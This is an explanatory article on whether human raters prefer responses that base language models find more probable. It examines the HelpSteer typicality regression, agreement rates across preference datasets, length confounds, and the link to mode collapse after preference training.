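# Correlation Between Base-Model Likelihood and Human Preference for Text

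## Text probability, human ratings and mode collapse: the terms needed

The correlation between base-model likelihood and human preference is the tendency of people who rate or compare texts to favour those to which a pretrained language model assigns higher probability. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT partly on such judgements, so the assistants can learn the same preference. This may be part of the reason assistants often repeat themselves.

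### How a base model scores a response

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. After "all" is added to the text, the model runs again and gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

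These probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the true next token more probable. A base model has gone through pretraining but no later training to act as an assistant. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the line "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush, followed by text about senators, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had the later training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

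The same machinery can score a text that somebody else wrote. A researcher feeds in the prompt followed by the response and records the probability the model gave to each token in the response. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the response given the prompt. This product quickly becomes tiny as the response gets longer, so researchers add up the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the total log-likelihood, measured in nats. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response. Dividing it by the number of tokens in the response gives the per-token log-likelihood, whose negative is the average surprise per token.

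Here are two responses to the question "What is the capital of France?", with invented probabilities:

| Response | Probability of each token | Total | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris. | 0.50, 0.60 | −1.20 | −0.60 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | 0.30, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | −1.79 | −0.26 |

The short answer has the higher total probability (0.30 against 0.17), but the long one is more predictable per token because nearly everything after its first word follows from it. The two measures can therefore rank the same pair in opposite orders. The usual cause is length, since every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one. A claim that raters prefer "more likely" text means little without knowing which measure was used.

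Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token (about 1.8 and 1.3 in the example). More predictable text has lower perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently, but it is safe to compare two responses under one base model.

Researchers often use a text's likelihood as a proxy for its typicality, or how conventional it is. They reason that a model trained on a vast amount of writing will give high probability to whatever is common in that writing. The proxy is imperfect because it measures convention only as it appears in the model's training text.

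### How judgements become preference data

One way to collect human judgements is to have people rate each response on a scale. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) generated four responses to each of 10,459 prompts with a 43-billion-parameter Nvidia model. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each response without comparing it to the other three, so the work grows in proportion to the number of responses.

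The more common way is to show annotators two responses and ask which is better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later Nvidia dataset that is a good example of current practice. They paired responses from different models and offered six options, "much better", "better" and "slightly better" in each direction, with no option for a tie. Three to five annotators judged each sample. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most, discarded the sample if those were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. Over 40,000 samples remained. The team discarded samples with large disagreement because they took it as a sign of an overly subjective task or a careless annotator. This is sensible quality control, but it also removes samples on which people's tastes differ, which may include those where some annotators liked an odd response.

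Either way, the result is a preference pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt, one of which a rater judged better. Researchers can turn marks into pairs by matching any two responses to a prompt and counting the one with the higher helpfulness mark as the winner. They can also use marks to select correctness-matched pairs, in which both responses received the same mark for correctness, so the rater presumably preferred one for some other reason.

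Lambert stresses that the preferred answer in a pair need not be correct, only better than the other, and that both may be right or both wrong. Other qualities then decide the choice, including some that the buyers of the data did not want to pay for. Lambert's list of known biases includes the response's opening words, its length, its formatting, and flattery of the user. A preference for conventional text would be another such bias.

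### From score differences to win probabilities

To get from pairs to numbers, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If response A scores 0.35 higher than response B, raters should choose A about 59% of the time, because 1/(1 + e^−0.35) ≈ 1/1.705 ≈ 0.587. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

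Over thousands of pairs, a 59% lean is regular enough for a training algorithm to pick up, though nobody could see it in a single judgement.

The model can also be used in reverse, to estimate scores from observed choices. A researcher can assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its correctness and its log-likelihood under a base model, then estimate the weights that best explain the raters' choices. A positive weight on log-likelihood means that, between equally correct responses, raters tend to prefer the more probable one.

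### Training on preferences, and mode collapse

Developers call everything after pretraining post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers to questions token by token, much as in pretraining. Developers then train on preference pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single score for a prompt and response. Training raises the preferred response's score above the rejected one's, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap into a probability. The assistant then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs,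 without a separate reward model, so that the probability of the preferred response rises, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. As Lambert explains, this also amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model, with the change in log-probability as the score. Both methods treat any consistent bias in the raters' choices as part of the signal, and neither has a step that marks it as unwanted.

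Mode collapse is a trained model's tendency to give a few similar outputs where many good ones exist. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked for a coffee joke five times and gave the same joke each time. In another of their tests, a model asked to name a US state answered California 95% of the time. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) is named after Elias, a lighthouse keeper who keeps appearing in model-written stories. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 language models, finds that different models also converge on the same answers. It credits the pseudonymous writer Janus with the earliest account of mode collapse in models trained by RLHF.

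There are many decent coffee jokes, and a rater choosing between two of them has little basis for preferring one. If raters lean, even slightly, toward the joke to which a base model assigns higher probability, then training on their choices rewards the assistant for telling that joke more often than the base model would. The studies of likelihood and preference all address whether this happens and whether the effect is strong enough to matter.

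### Where the question came from

An older belief held that probable text is good text. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) traces this belief through a decade of work on text generation. The reasoning was that a model fitted to human writing gives high probability to human-like text, which people should like. This belief led engineers to build sampling methods that stop a model from choosing its least probable tokens, and these methods improved the text. Researchers also began reporting perplexity as a measure of quality. The HelpSteer team, for example, used the perplexity of responses under a Llama 2 base model to measure their coherence.

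Text quality rose with probability up to a point and then fell, according to Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They recall that the most probable output of a translation model was often the empty string, and that searching for the most probable text in open-ended writing produced dull, generic prose. Their own experiments used GPT-2 and BART, which are far weaker than today's models, but the pattern has stayed in the literature. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) still starts from the premise that quality drops at both ends of the likelihood range. "Typical" has two meanings in this work. Information theorists call a string typical when its surprise is close to the average for the source, and Meister and colleagues found the best text roughly there. In the newer work on preferences, typicality means high likelihood.

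In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed that human judgements of quality favour probable text more than its quality justifies, and named this typicality bias. They cite well-known psychological findings that people prefer what they have met before and tend to find easily read statements truer and better. Earlier explanations of mode collapse had mostly blamed the algorithms, for instance the use of one reward model for people with different tastes. If Zhang and colleagues are right, even a perfect reward model and a perfect optimizer would narrow the outputs, because people's choices already favour typical text. Their evidence includes a positive weight on likelihood estimated from the HelpSteer ratings. In their theory, training raises the base model's probabilities to a power above one.

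### Three separate questions

The proposal makes three claims that need different evidence, but papers that cite it tend to accept or reject all three together.

To test whether base-model likelihood correlates with human preference, researchers can score both responses in many preference pairs under a base model and check whether the preferred response is the more probable one more than half the time. This test does not identify the cause of any correlation.

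The correlation between likelihood and human preference may partly reflect other qualities that raters value, such as accuracy. Base models often give true statements higher probability than false ones, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would still pick the more probable response more often than chance. Comparing pairs matched for correctness removes much of this effect but not all of it, because a five-point scale is coarse and two responses with the same score can still differ in accuracy, as well as in clarity or layout. A positive weight on likelihood is therefore evidence that raters prefer conventional text only to the extent that the controls capture the other things they care about. If clear sentences are usually probable ones, part of the preference for probable text is good judgement rather than bias.

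Even if raters lean toward probable text, this may contribute little to mode collapse, because preference pairs are only one influence on the finished model. SFT comes earlier and could narrow the outputs on its own. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models after SFT can be either too uniform or too varied relative to the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, without raters, on problems whose answers a program can check. The 2026 paper repeats the finding about annotators and correctness-matched pairs without qualification, which suggests the 2025 proposal was quickly accepted.

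*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models and found that they were repetitive on common forms and topics but nearly as diverse as human poems when the prompt was rare or unusual. In this case, mode collapse meant that the models could still write varied poems but seldom did so by default. A preference for probable text would have a similar effect, because it makes unusual poems rarer without making them impossible, but so would other causes.

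## The HelpSteer regression and its typicality weight

To measure how much people favor probable text, a researcher needs a separate measure of each response's quality. Most preference datasets record only which response won. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer because it has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. From it they estimated the typicality weight, α, which is the coefficient on log-likelihood in a model of human preference. Their four estimates range from 0.46 to 0.65, but the meaning of these values depends heavily on the data and the units.

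### The dataset

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer at Nvidia because models trained on earlier preference data could learn to favour long answers just for their length. They wanted separate ratings for the qualities that make an answer useful. Scale AI, a data annotation company, wrote about half of the prompts, and the rest were generated from templates. The team discarded about a fifth of its initial set.

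The prompts cover eight kinds of task. Open question answering, generation, and brainstorming each make up about a tenth. The other five are rewriting, summarization, classification, extraction, and closed question answering, in which the answer must come from a supplied passage. Prompts for these five usually include a reference text, and Wang and colleagues gave these tasks extra weight because Open Assistant, an earlier dataset built by volunteers, had few of them. The average prompt is therefore about 2,500 characters long, five times the length of the average response.

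This affects what likelihood measures, because a base model easily predicts wording that already appears in the prompt. A summary that stays close to its source will get a high likelihood even if the source is very odd. On such tasks, a high score may mean the response is faithful, which is what the rater was looking for. Jokes and stories, where people complain most about mode collapse, are a small part of HelpSteer.

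A single Nvidia model wrote all the responses, so raters could not favour one developer's house style over another's. The sampling settings also excluded the model's least likely words, because at each step it could choose only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 80%. An α fitted to this data therefore describes choices between fairly ordinary responses, and extending it to very improbable text would be risky.

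The annotators had to pass an English assessment and take a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample responses. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Nvidia then ran its own checks, after which 37,120 rated responses remained. The table below summarizes how the guidelines define the five attributes. Its last two columns come from the team's analysis.

| Attribute (0–4) | What the guidelines ask about | Mean mark | Correlation with helpfulness |
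|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall | 2.79 | |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and the response covers everything asked for | 2.84 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | Whether it is consistent, easy to follow and free of repetition | 3.30 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | Whether the language is a child's or an expert's | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| Verbosity | Whether it is direct or wordy | 1.53 | 0.26 |

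The correctness mark covers completeness as well as accuracy, so controlling for it controls for both. Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add almost nothing once correctness is known. The main estimate of α comes from the remaining variation, in pairs with equal correctness but unequal helpfulness.

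### From the equation to the fit

Zhang and colleagues start from an equation for the reward, meaning the score that raters implicitly give to a response y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real value of the response for the task, π_ref is the base model, and log π_ref(y | x) is the log-likelihood of the response given the prompt. The last term, ε, is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is zero, raters reward only real value, and if it is positive, they also reward typicality.

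The reward r and the true value r_true can't be observed directly, so the regression uses HelpSteer's helpfulness rating in place of r and its correctness rating in place of r_true.

Next they paired responses to the same prompt and worked with differences. Subtracting one response's equation from the other's removes ε, because both responses share a prompt. If the two also have the same correctness mark, the r_true terms cancel as well, at least on paper. The difference in reward is then α times the difference in log-likelihood, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a probability:

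P(A marked more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)))

In this formula, ℓ is the per-token log-likelihood. Logistic regression with a single predictor finds the α that makes the observed winners most probable. If likelihood had no bearing on helpfulness, the best α would be close to zero and the formula would give about 50% for every pair.

Zhang and colleagues built each "choice" between A and B from two separate scores, so no annotator actually chose between them. The guidelines told annotators to expect a prompt with "a variable number of outputs", so one person may often have scored all four responses, though Wang and colleagues do not confirm it. If different people scored A and B, a difference in strictness could produce a preference that neither person held. There is no reason to expect this noise to correlate with likelihood, so it would push α toward zero and could not create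 a positive value.

The equation contains the total log-likelihood, but the regression uses the per-token average, so the published α is a weight on nats per token. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a difference of one nat per token is a difference of 100 nats in total, so an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.0057 on the total. Putting 0.57 into the equation as printed therefore overstates the effect a hundredfold for responses of that length, which matters when theorists use α to predict how far training narrows a model's outputs.

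The likelihoods came from two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 Base. Neither model wrote the responses, so α does not simply reflect how closely a response matches its author's usual writing. The results from the two models agree, so the finding is less likely to be a quirk of one model's training text.

Four responses to a prompt make six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. The pairs are therefore not independent, since one very good response can win three times. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues used cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for related outcomes within a group. They do not say how they grouped the pairs, but it was presumably by prompt.

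### The estimates

Zhang and colleagues ran the regression twice with each base model, first on 6,874 correctness-matched pairs and then on 28,283 pairs with the difference in correctness marks as another predictor. The last two columns of the table are derived from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Base model | Pairs used | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per SD | Swing from −1 to +1 SD | One SD, in nats per token (derived) | Win rate at +1 SD (derived) |
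|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 matched | 0.569 | 0.073 | 1.42 | +17 points | 0.62 | 59% |
| GLM-4.5 | 6,874 matched | 0.649 | 0.072 | 1.47 | +19 points | 0.59 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted | 0.456 | 0.048 | 1.80 | +28 points | 1.29 | 64% |
| GLM-4.5 | 28,283, adjusted | 0.489 | 0.048 | 1.83 | +29 points | 1.24 | 65% |

SD is the standard deviation of the difference in per-token log-likelihood between the two responses in a pair. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The odds ratio is the factor by which those odds change when the difference in log-likelihood grows by one SD.

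All four weights are clearly positive. Both matched estimates have p-values below 10⁻¹⁴, and the 95% interval for the Llama one runs from about 0.43 to 0.71. After correction for clustering, its standard error is 0.073, which is about what 2,000 independent pairs would give with a spread of 0.62 nats per token. The 6,874 pairs therefore contain less than a third of the information that the same number of independent pairs would.

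### What α means for a single pair

The p-value shows that the lean exists, but judging its size also requires the SD. Zhang and colleagues do not report the SD, but it can be calculated from the odds ratio per SD (1.42) and α (0.569). In a logistic model, the odds ratio per SD equals e^(α × SD), so the SD is ln(1.42) / 0.569 = 0.351 / 0.569, or about 0.62 nats per token.

Suppose two responses to the same prompt have the same correctness mark, and response A is one SD more typical than response B. A's tokens are then, on average, about 1.85 times as probable as B's (e^0.62 ≈ 1.85), which is a big gap between two answers from the same model. The formula gives A a 59% chance of the higher helpfulness mark (1.42 / 2.42).

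The most quoted figure from this work, 17 to 19 points, is often misread. It is the change in A's probability of winning when A goes from one SD less typical than B to one SD more typical. Under Llama, that probability rises from 41% to 59%. The change in typicality is two SDs, and many pairs are much closer together than that.

Press accounts left this out. Analytics Vidhya reported that annotators preferred typical answers "about 17–19% more often". The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* went further, saying that raters "almost always picked" the answers that base models ranked as most likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues wrote in their own post that annotators "consistently prefer" familiar text. That is defensible if "consistently" means on average over thousands of pairs, but a casual reader will take it to mean nearly every time.

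A better summary figure is how often the more typical response wins across all the matched pairs, whatever their gap in likelihood. If the differences in likelihood follow a bell curve, the more typical response wins about 57% of the time under either base model. If extreme differences are more common than in a bell curve but the SD is the same, the rate drops to about 56%. At 57%, the more typical response would win roughly 3,900 of the 6,874 pairs and lose roughly 2,950. The same team counted agreement rates directly on other preference datasets, and most were within a few points of these estimates.

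Like the 59% lean in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, a 57% lean is too small to notice in one judgement but regular enough to learn from thousands. This is because the other reasons for choosing between equally correct answers vary from prompt to prompt, while this one consistently favours the same kind of answer.

### Why the adjusted weight is smaller and its odds ratio larger

With all 28,283 pairs, α falls by a fifth under Llama and by a quarter under GLM, but the odds ratio rises from 1.42 to 1.80 under Llama and from 1.47 to 1.83 under GLM.

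The full sample has a smaller α than the matched sample but a larger odds ratio, because α is a weight per nat, the odds ratio is per SD, and the SD is much larger in the full sample. The same calculation as before gives an SD of 1.29 nats per token for Llama in the full sample, against 0.62 among the matched pairs. Multiplying weight by SD gives 0.456 × 1.29 ≈ 0.59 for the full sample and 0.569 × 0.62 ≈ 0.35 for the matched one, and raising e to those powers gives the odds ratios of 1.80 and 1.42.

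The spread is wider in the full sample because it includes pairs that differ in correctness. Those pairs must have an SD of around 1.4 nats per token to bring the overall SD up to 1.29. This would be expected if many of the wrong answers are also strange, such as responses that stray from the supplied passage or break down halfway.

The 28-to-29-point swing is the largest number in the table, but it is therefore a poor measure of the bias at equal quality. It applies when two equally correct responses differ by 1.29 nats per token, which is about two SDs among the matched pairs. If the gaps are normally distributed, fewer than one matched pair in twenty differs by that much. The matched rows give a better measure.

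The fall in α is harder to explain. Some of it could be sampling error. The effect of likelihood may also level off when the gap is large, which would give a straight line fitted to widely spread data a gentler slope. And the adjustment assumes that each extra point of correctness changes the log-odds by the same amount, so the step from 0 to 1 counts as much as the step from 3 to 4. Zhang and colleagues do not report the coefficient on correctness, which would show how many nats per token are worth one point of correctness to a rater. That is the most natural way to judge whether the typicality bonus is large.

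### Correctness marks as a control

Errors in the correctness marks could bias α in either direction. The more familiar worry is that answers with equal marks differ in accuracy, which would make α too high. But α could be too low if HelpSteer's annotators find easily read statements truer, as in the psychological research that Zhang and colleagues cite. They might then give a 3 for correctness to both a smooth answer with a small error and an awkward answer with none. If the smooth answer wins on helpfulness, the regression counts this as a preference for typical text between equally good answers, when the annotators actually preferred the worse one. Because the correctness marks already contain part of the bias, α would understate it.

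HelpSteer cannot separate these two effects because all of its ratings are human judgments. Separating them would require responses whose correctness had been checked by other means, such as arithmetic answers or facts looked up in a source. Without such data, α is best read as the preference for typical text that remains after controlling for the annotators' own correctness ratings, which is a narrower quantity than the one in the equation.

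### Details missing from the published method

Zhang and colleagues posted three versions of the paper within ten days in October 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it for 2026. They had also submitted it anonymously to another conference, ICLR, with an identical table of estimates. Neither the October text nor the ICLR submission describes a control for length, a rule for ties in helpfulness, or the format in which the base models received the prompts. The released code includes a replication guide for the prompting experiments in sections 5 to 8, but its documentation lists no script for the regression in section 3.

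Of the three, the missing length term is the most serious. The per-token average still depends on length, as the "Paris." example showed, and HelpSteer's annotators gave somewhat higher helpfulness marks to wordier answers. Part of α could therefore be a preference for longer responses, and no one can work out how much from the published figures. The same dataset includes verbosity and coherence marks, which would have been easy to add to the regression.

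Zhang and colleagues very likely dropped tied pairs before fitting the regression. A logistic fit needs a winner in each pair, and two responses rated on a five-point scale will often get the same helpfulness mark. The full dataset has 37,120 responses to 10,459 prompts, which form at least 48,600 within-prompt pairs, however the responses are distributed. Zhang and colleagues report only 28,283 pairs, which they describe as all the within-prompt pairs. They used only the training portion of the data, but that portion would have to lack about two-fifths of the pairs to account for the difference.

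If so, the 57% applies only to pairs in which the annotators' marks differed. Helpfulness follows correctness so closely that, among responses with equal correctness, tied pairs may well outnumber untied ones. If there were one tied pair for every untied one, and each tie counted as half a win, the more typical response would win about 53% or 54% of the time. The 57% is the relevant number for a developer who builds preference pairs from marks, because a tie has no winner and never enters training. The lower figure is closer for a claim about human taste in general.

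The prompt format can change the scores. If a researcher pastes the response straight after the prompt, the base model may give most of its probability to another sentence of the prompt, and the first few tokens of the response will score badly. Putting a label such as "Answer:" between the two reduces the penalty. Those first tokens hardly affect the average in a 200-token summary, but they can make up the whole response in a classification task, where the answer may be a single word. Short answers could therefore look improbable for reasons unrelated to how conventional they are, and any tendency of raters to mark short answers down would then show up as a preference for typical text.

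## How often raters prefer the more probable response

Most preference datasets lack the separate quality scores used in the HelpSteer regression, but researchers can still count how often the preferred response in a pair is also the more probable one under a language model. This share is called the agreement rate, and it would be 50% by chance.

### What the count leaves out

The agreement rate gives every pair equal weight, whether the two responses differ by 0.01 or 2 nats per token in log-likelihood. It therefore depends on how different the texts are, as well as on the raters.

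The HelpSteer regression shows how much the size of the likelihood gap can matter. With an α of 0.57 and a typical gap of 0.62 nats per token, the more probable response wins about 57% of the time. If the same raters, with the same taste, judged pairs with gaps half as wide, the rate would drop to about 53.5%, and with gaps twice as wide it would rise to about 63% (assuming, as before, that the gaps follow a bell curve). Two datasets may therefore have different agreement rates only because the responses in one vary more in likelihood.

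The rate also has no control for quality, so part of any lean above 50% may come from raters choosing the more accurate answer.

### Four datasets and five base models

The main count with recent base models is in an appendix by Zhang and colleagues, who call the agreement rate the "typicality bias rate". They drew 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and scored them under five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Humans rated two of the datasets, TL;DR (OpenAI's collection of choices between summaries of Reddit posts) and HelpSteer2 (Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer). GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, and Skywork Preference combines annotations from different sources.

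The table's values are the bar labels in the paper's figure, matched to the models in the order of its legend. The averages are calculated from those values.

| Base model | TL;DR (human) | HelpSteer2 (human) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Skywork (mixed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.4% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 59.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.6% | 60.8% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 56.2% | 58.0% | 58.8% | 56.8% |
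| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 58.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.4% | 59.8% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| Average | 53.8% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 59.9% | 57.8% |

The rate exceeds chance by 4 to 12 percentage points in 18 of the 20 results, although Zhang and colleagues write that it does so consistently. The two 4-billion-parameter models on TL;DR exceed chance by only 2.4 and 1.6 points. With 2,500 pairs, the 95% interval extends about two points to either side, so Qwen's 1.6-point result is consistent with raters having no preference for the more probable response.

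The conclusion about "human annotators" should also be narrower, because only TL;DR and HelpSteer2 record the choices of people alone. In HelpSteer2, raters chose the more probable response 58.6% of the time on average. That is close to the 57% derived from the correctness-matched HelpSteer pairs, but the HelpSteer2 pairs were not matched for correctness, so some of the 58.6% must come from raters choosing the more accurate answer. The average for TL;DR, the dataset with the longest history in this field, is five points lower, which makes its raters' preference for the more probable response less than half as far above 50%.

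They also claim that larger models show higher rates. This mostly holds within a family. Moving from Gemma 4B to 27B adds 1.9, 0.6, 2.7 and 0.0 points across the four columns, and moving from Llama 8B to 70B adds 2.2, 3.6, 1.5 and 0.8. If the two sizes rank nine pairs in ten the same way, a change of more than about 1.2 points is unlikely to be luck, and five of the eight changes are larger than that. The claim fails across families, because Qwen3 4B, one of the two smallest models, produced the two highest values in the figure and a higher average than Gemma 27B. Two families with two sizes each are also weak evidence for a trend.

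Even if the trend is real, it does not favour the bias explanation. A larger base model better predicts what a competent writer would say next, so its probabilities should track accuracy and clarity more closely. Raters who cared only about quality would then prefer its more probable response more often.

The appendix doesn't specify whether "higher likelihood" means the total or the per-token average, and the choice matters a great deal. It very likely means the average, because the same team used the average in their regression and because using totals lowers the rate to well below 50% on several other datasets.

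### Summaries from one model at a time

OpenAI researchers had made a stricter count five years earlier, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, paid people to choose between summaries, and compared those choices with several automatic measures. The models are tiny by current standards, so the numbers are dated. The design's best feature, which none of the later counts copied, is that both summaries in each pair came from the same model, as in HelpSteer, and at the same temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model samples unlikely words.

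Comparing only summaries by the same writer removes a serious confounder. The full TL;DR dataset includes pairs that set one model's summary against another's, or against the Reddit poster's own. If the better writer also writes more predictably, the agreement rate goes up even if likelihood is unrelated to raters' preferences between two texts by the same writer.

Two other features differ from the count by Zhang and colleagues. The scorers were supervised summarizers, which are base models trained further on human-written Reddit summaries, so a high score meant that a summary was typical of Reddit summaries. The score was almost certainly the total log-likelihood, which tends to be lower for longer texts, since the longer summary scored higher in only 26% to 36% of pairs.

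The table shows how often each measure agreed with a labeler's choice.

| Who wrote both summaries | Log-likelihood, 1.3B scorer | Log-likelihood, 6.7B scorer | Another labeler | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, Reddit posts | 58.7% | 61.9% | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B supervised model, Reddit posts | 54.5% | 54.3% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B model trained on human feedback, Reddit posts | 48.0% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 62.3% |
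| 6.7B supervised model, news articles | 45.7% | 47.6% | 66.9% | 66.5% |

The labeler column shows how often two people agreed when they judged the same pair of Reddit summaries from a supervised model. They agreed only about 70% of the time, so no measure can be expected to do much better than that against a single labeler. The reward model reached that rate. For the 1.3B model's summaries, log-likelihood beat chance by 9 to 12 percentage points and a second labeler beat it by 19, so log-likelihood was roughly half as informative as another person's opinion. For the 6.7B model's summaries, it was about a fifth as informative.

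On the 6.7B model's summaries, log-likelihood also matched the labelers less often than two very crude rules did. Choosing the longer summary matched them 56.9% of the time, and choosing the one that copied more from the post matched them 56.4% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that log-likelihood agreed poorly with people and did not pursue it further, since they wanted to show that a reward model did better.

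In the first three rows, the correlation shrinks as the writer improves. With the 6.7B scorer, the rate falls from 61.9% to 54.3% and then to 47.3%, and each step is about three standard errors. The evidence that raters prefer the less probable text is weaker. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, the 47.3% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the true rate could easily be 50%. On news articles, the 1.3B scorer's 45.7% is three standard errors below chance, while the 6.7B scorer's 47.6% is less than two.

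One plausible reason for the correlation to fade as the model improves is that an unlikely word from a weak model is often a mistake, such as a wrong name or a word that makes the sentence incoherent, and labelers reject the summary for it. An unlikely word from a better model is more often just a different phrasing. The summaries may also become more alike as the model improves, and smaller differences pull the rate toward 50%, as in the HelpSteer calculation. Neither effect can take the rate below 50%, but length can, because a longer summary usually has a lower total log-probability and labelers preferred the longer one in 54% to 62% of pairs. The rate may also fall below 50% if a model that has learned the raters' preference for probable text overshoots it, so that they prefer its less probable outputs.

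The evidence does not establish that this decline has continued to the present. Zhang and colleagues found rates of 56% to 62% in HelpSteer2 and Skywork, where much newer models wrote the responses. However, they did not require both responses in a pair to come from the same writer, and they probably used a different measure of likelihood, so the two results do not contradict each other. Nobody has repeated the 2020 design using a current base model to score responses written by a current assistant.

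### Chat data, and the choice between total and average

Two later papers measured this on chatbot conversations while developing training methods. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced *RRHF*, which trains a model until its per-token log-likelihoods rank responses in the order a reward model would. To show that this was necessary, they scored a test set from HH, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, before and after training. The chosen reply was the more probable one in 45.1% of pairs under LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and in the same share under Alpaca, which is LLaMA after supervised fine-tuning. RRHF raised the figure from slightly below chance to 61.8%, compared with 68.5% for the reward model.

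A large gap in mean perplexity does not show that raters usually prefer the more probable reply. In the same paper, the chosen replies in HH had a mean perplexity of 21 under a small GPT-2 model and the rejected ones 121, yet under LLaMA the chosen reply was the more probable one in fewer than half of the pairs. The two results come from different models, but they would be compatible even with a single model. Perplexity is an exponential, so a few very improbable rejected replies can greatly raise the mean while barely changing the number of pairs in which the chosen reply is more probable.

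Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) provide a broader set of counts in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They scored up to 1,000 pairs from each dataset under 14 open models and reported every result with both the total log-likelihood and the per-token average. Seven of the models were raw base models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among those seven.

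| Dataset | Source of the preference | Per-token average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, test portion | Crowdworkers | 50–53% | 46–47% |
| HH, training portion | Crowdworkers | 53–54% | 46–47% |
| Alpaca Farm, ties removed | Several raters per pair | 50–54% | 40–42% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | Votes on Reddit comments | 41–45% | 24–25% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training | Votes on Reddit comments | 56–58% | 35–36% |
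| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Synthetic pairs of model answers | 82–94% | 66–78% |

On the two datasets with paid raters, HH and Alpaca Farm, raters preferred the more probable response, measured by per-token average, 50% to 54% of the time. A sample of 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about three points, so several of these results are indistinguishable from chance. These rates are lower than those on HelpSteer2 and close to those on TL;DR. The difference may come partly from the age and size of the base models and partly from the data, because a single crowdworker made each HH judgement.

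Switching to total log-likelihood turns a slight positive lean into a negative one on every human dataset except the Reddit votes. In the training portion of those votes, a clear positive lean becomes a large negative one, and in the test portion, a negative lean becomes much larger. The effect of length is clear in one pair from HH, where a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will check the reviews. The rater preferred a long paragraph of advice on comparing providers to the reply "You're welcome." A model that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned gave the short reply a total log-likelihood 458 nats higher, almost entirely because it has fewer words.

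The two portions of the Reddit dataset give agreement rates of about 43% and 58% under the same seven models and the same measure. Chen and colleagues do not explain the gap. Sampling error is far too small to account for it, so the portions must differ in topic, comment length or something else that affects likelihood. A single agreement rate from one sample therefore deserves caution. Rates on the synthetic dataset exceed 90%, probably because one answer in each pair is plainly worse, and are weak evidence about raters' taste.

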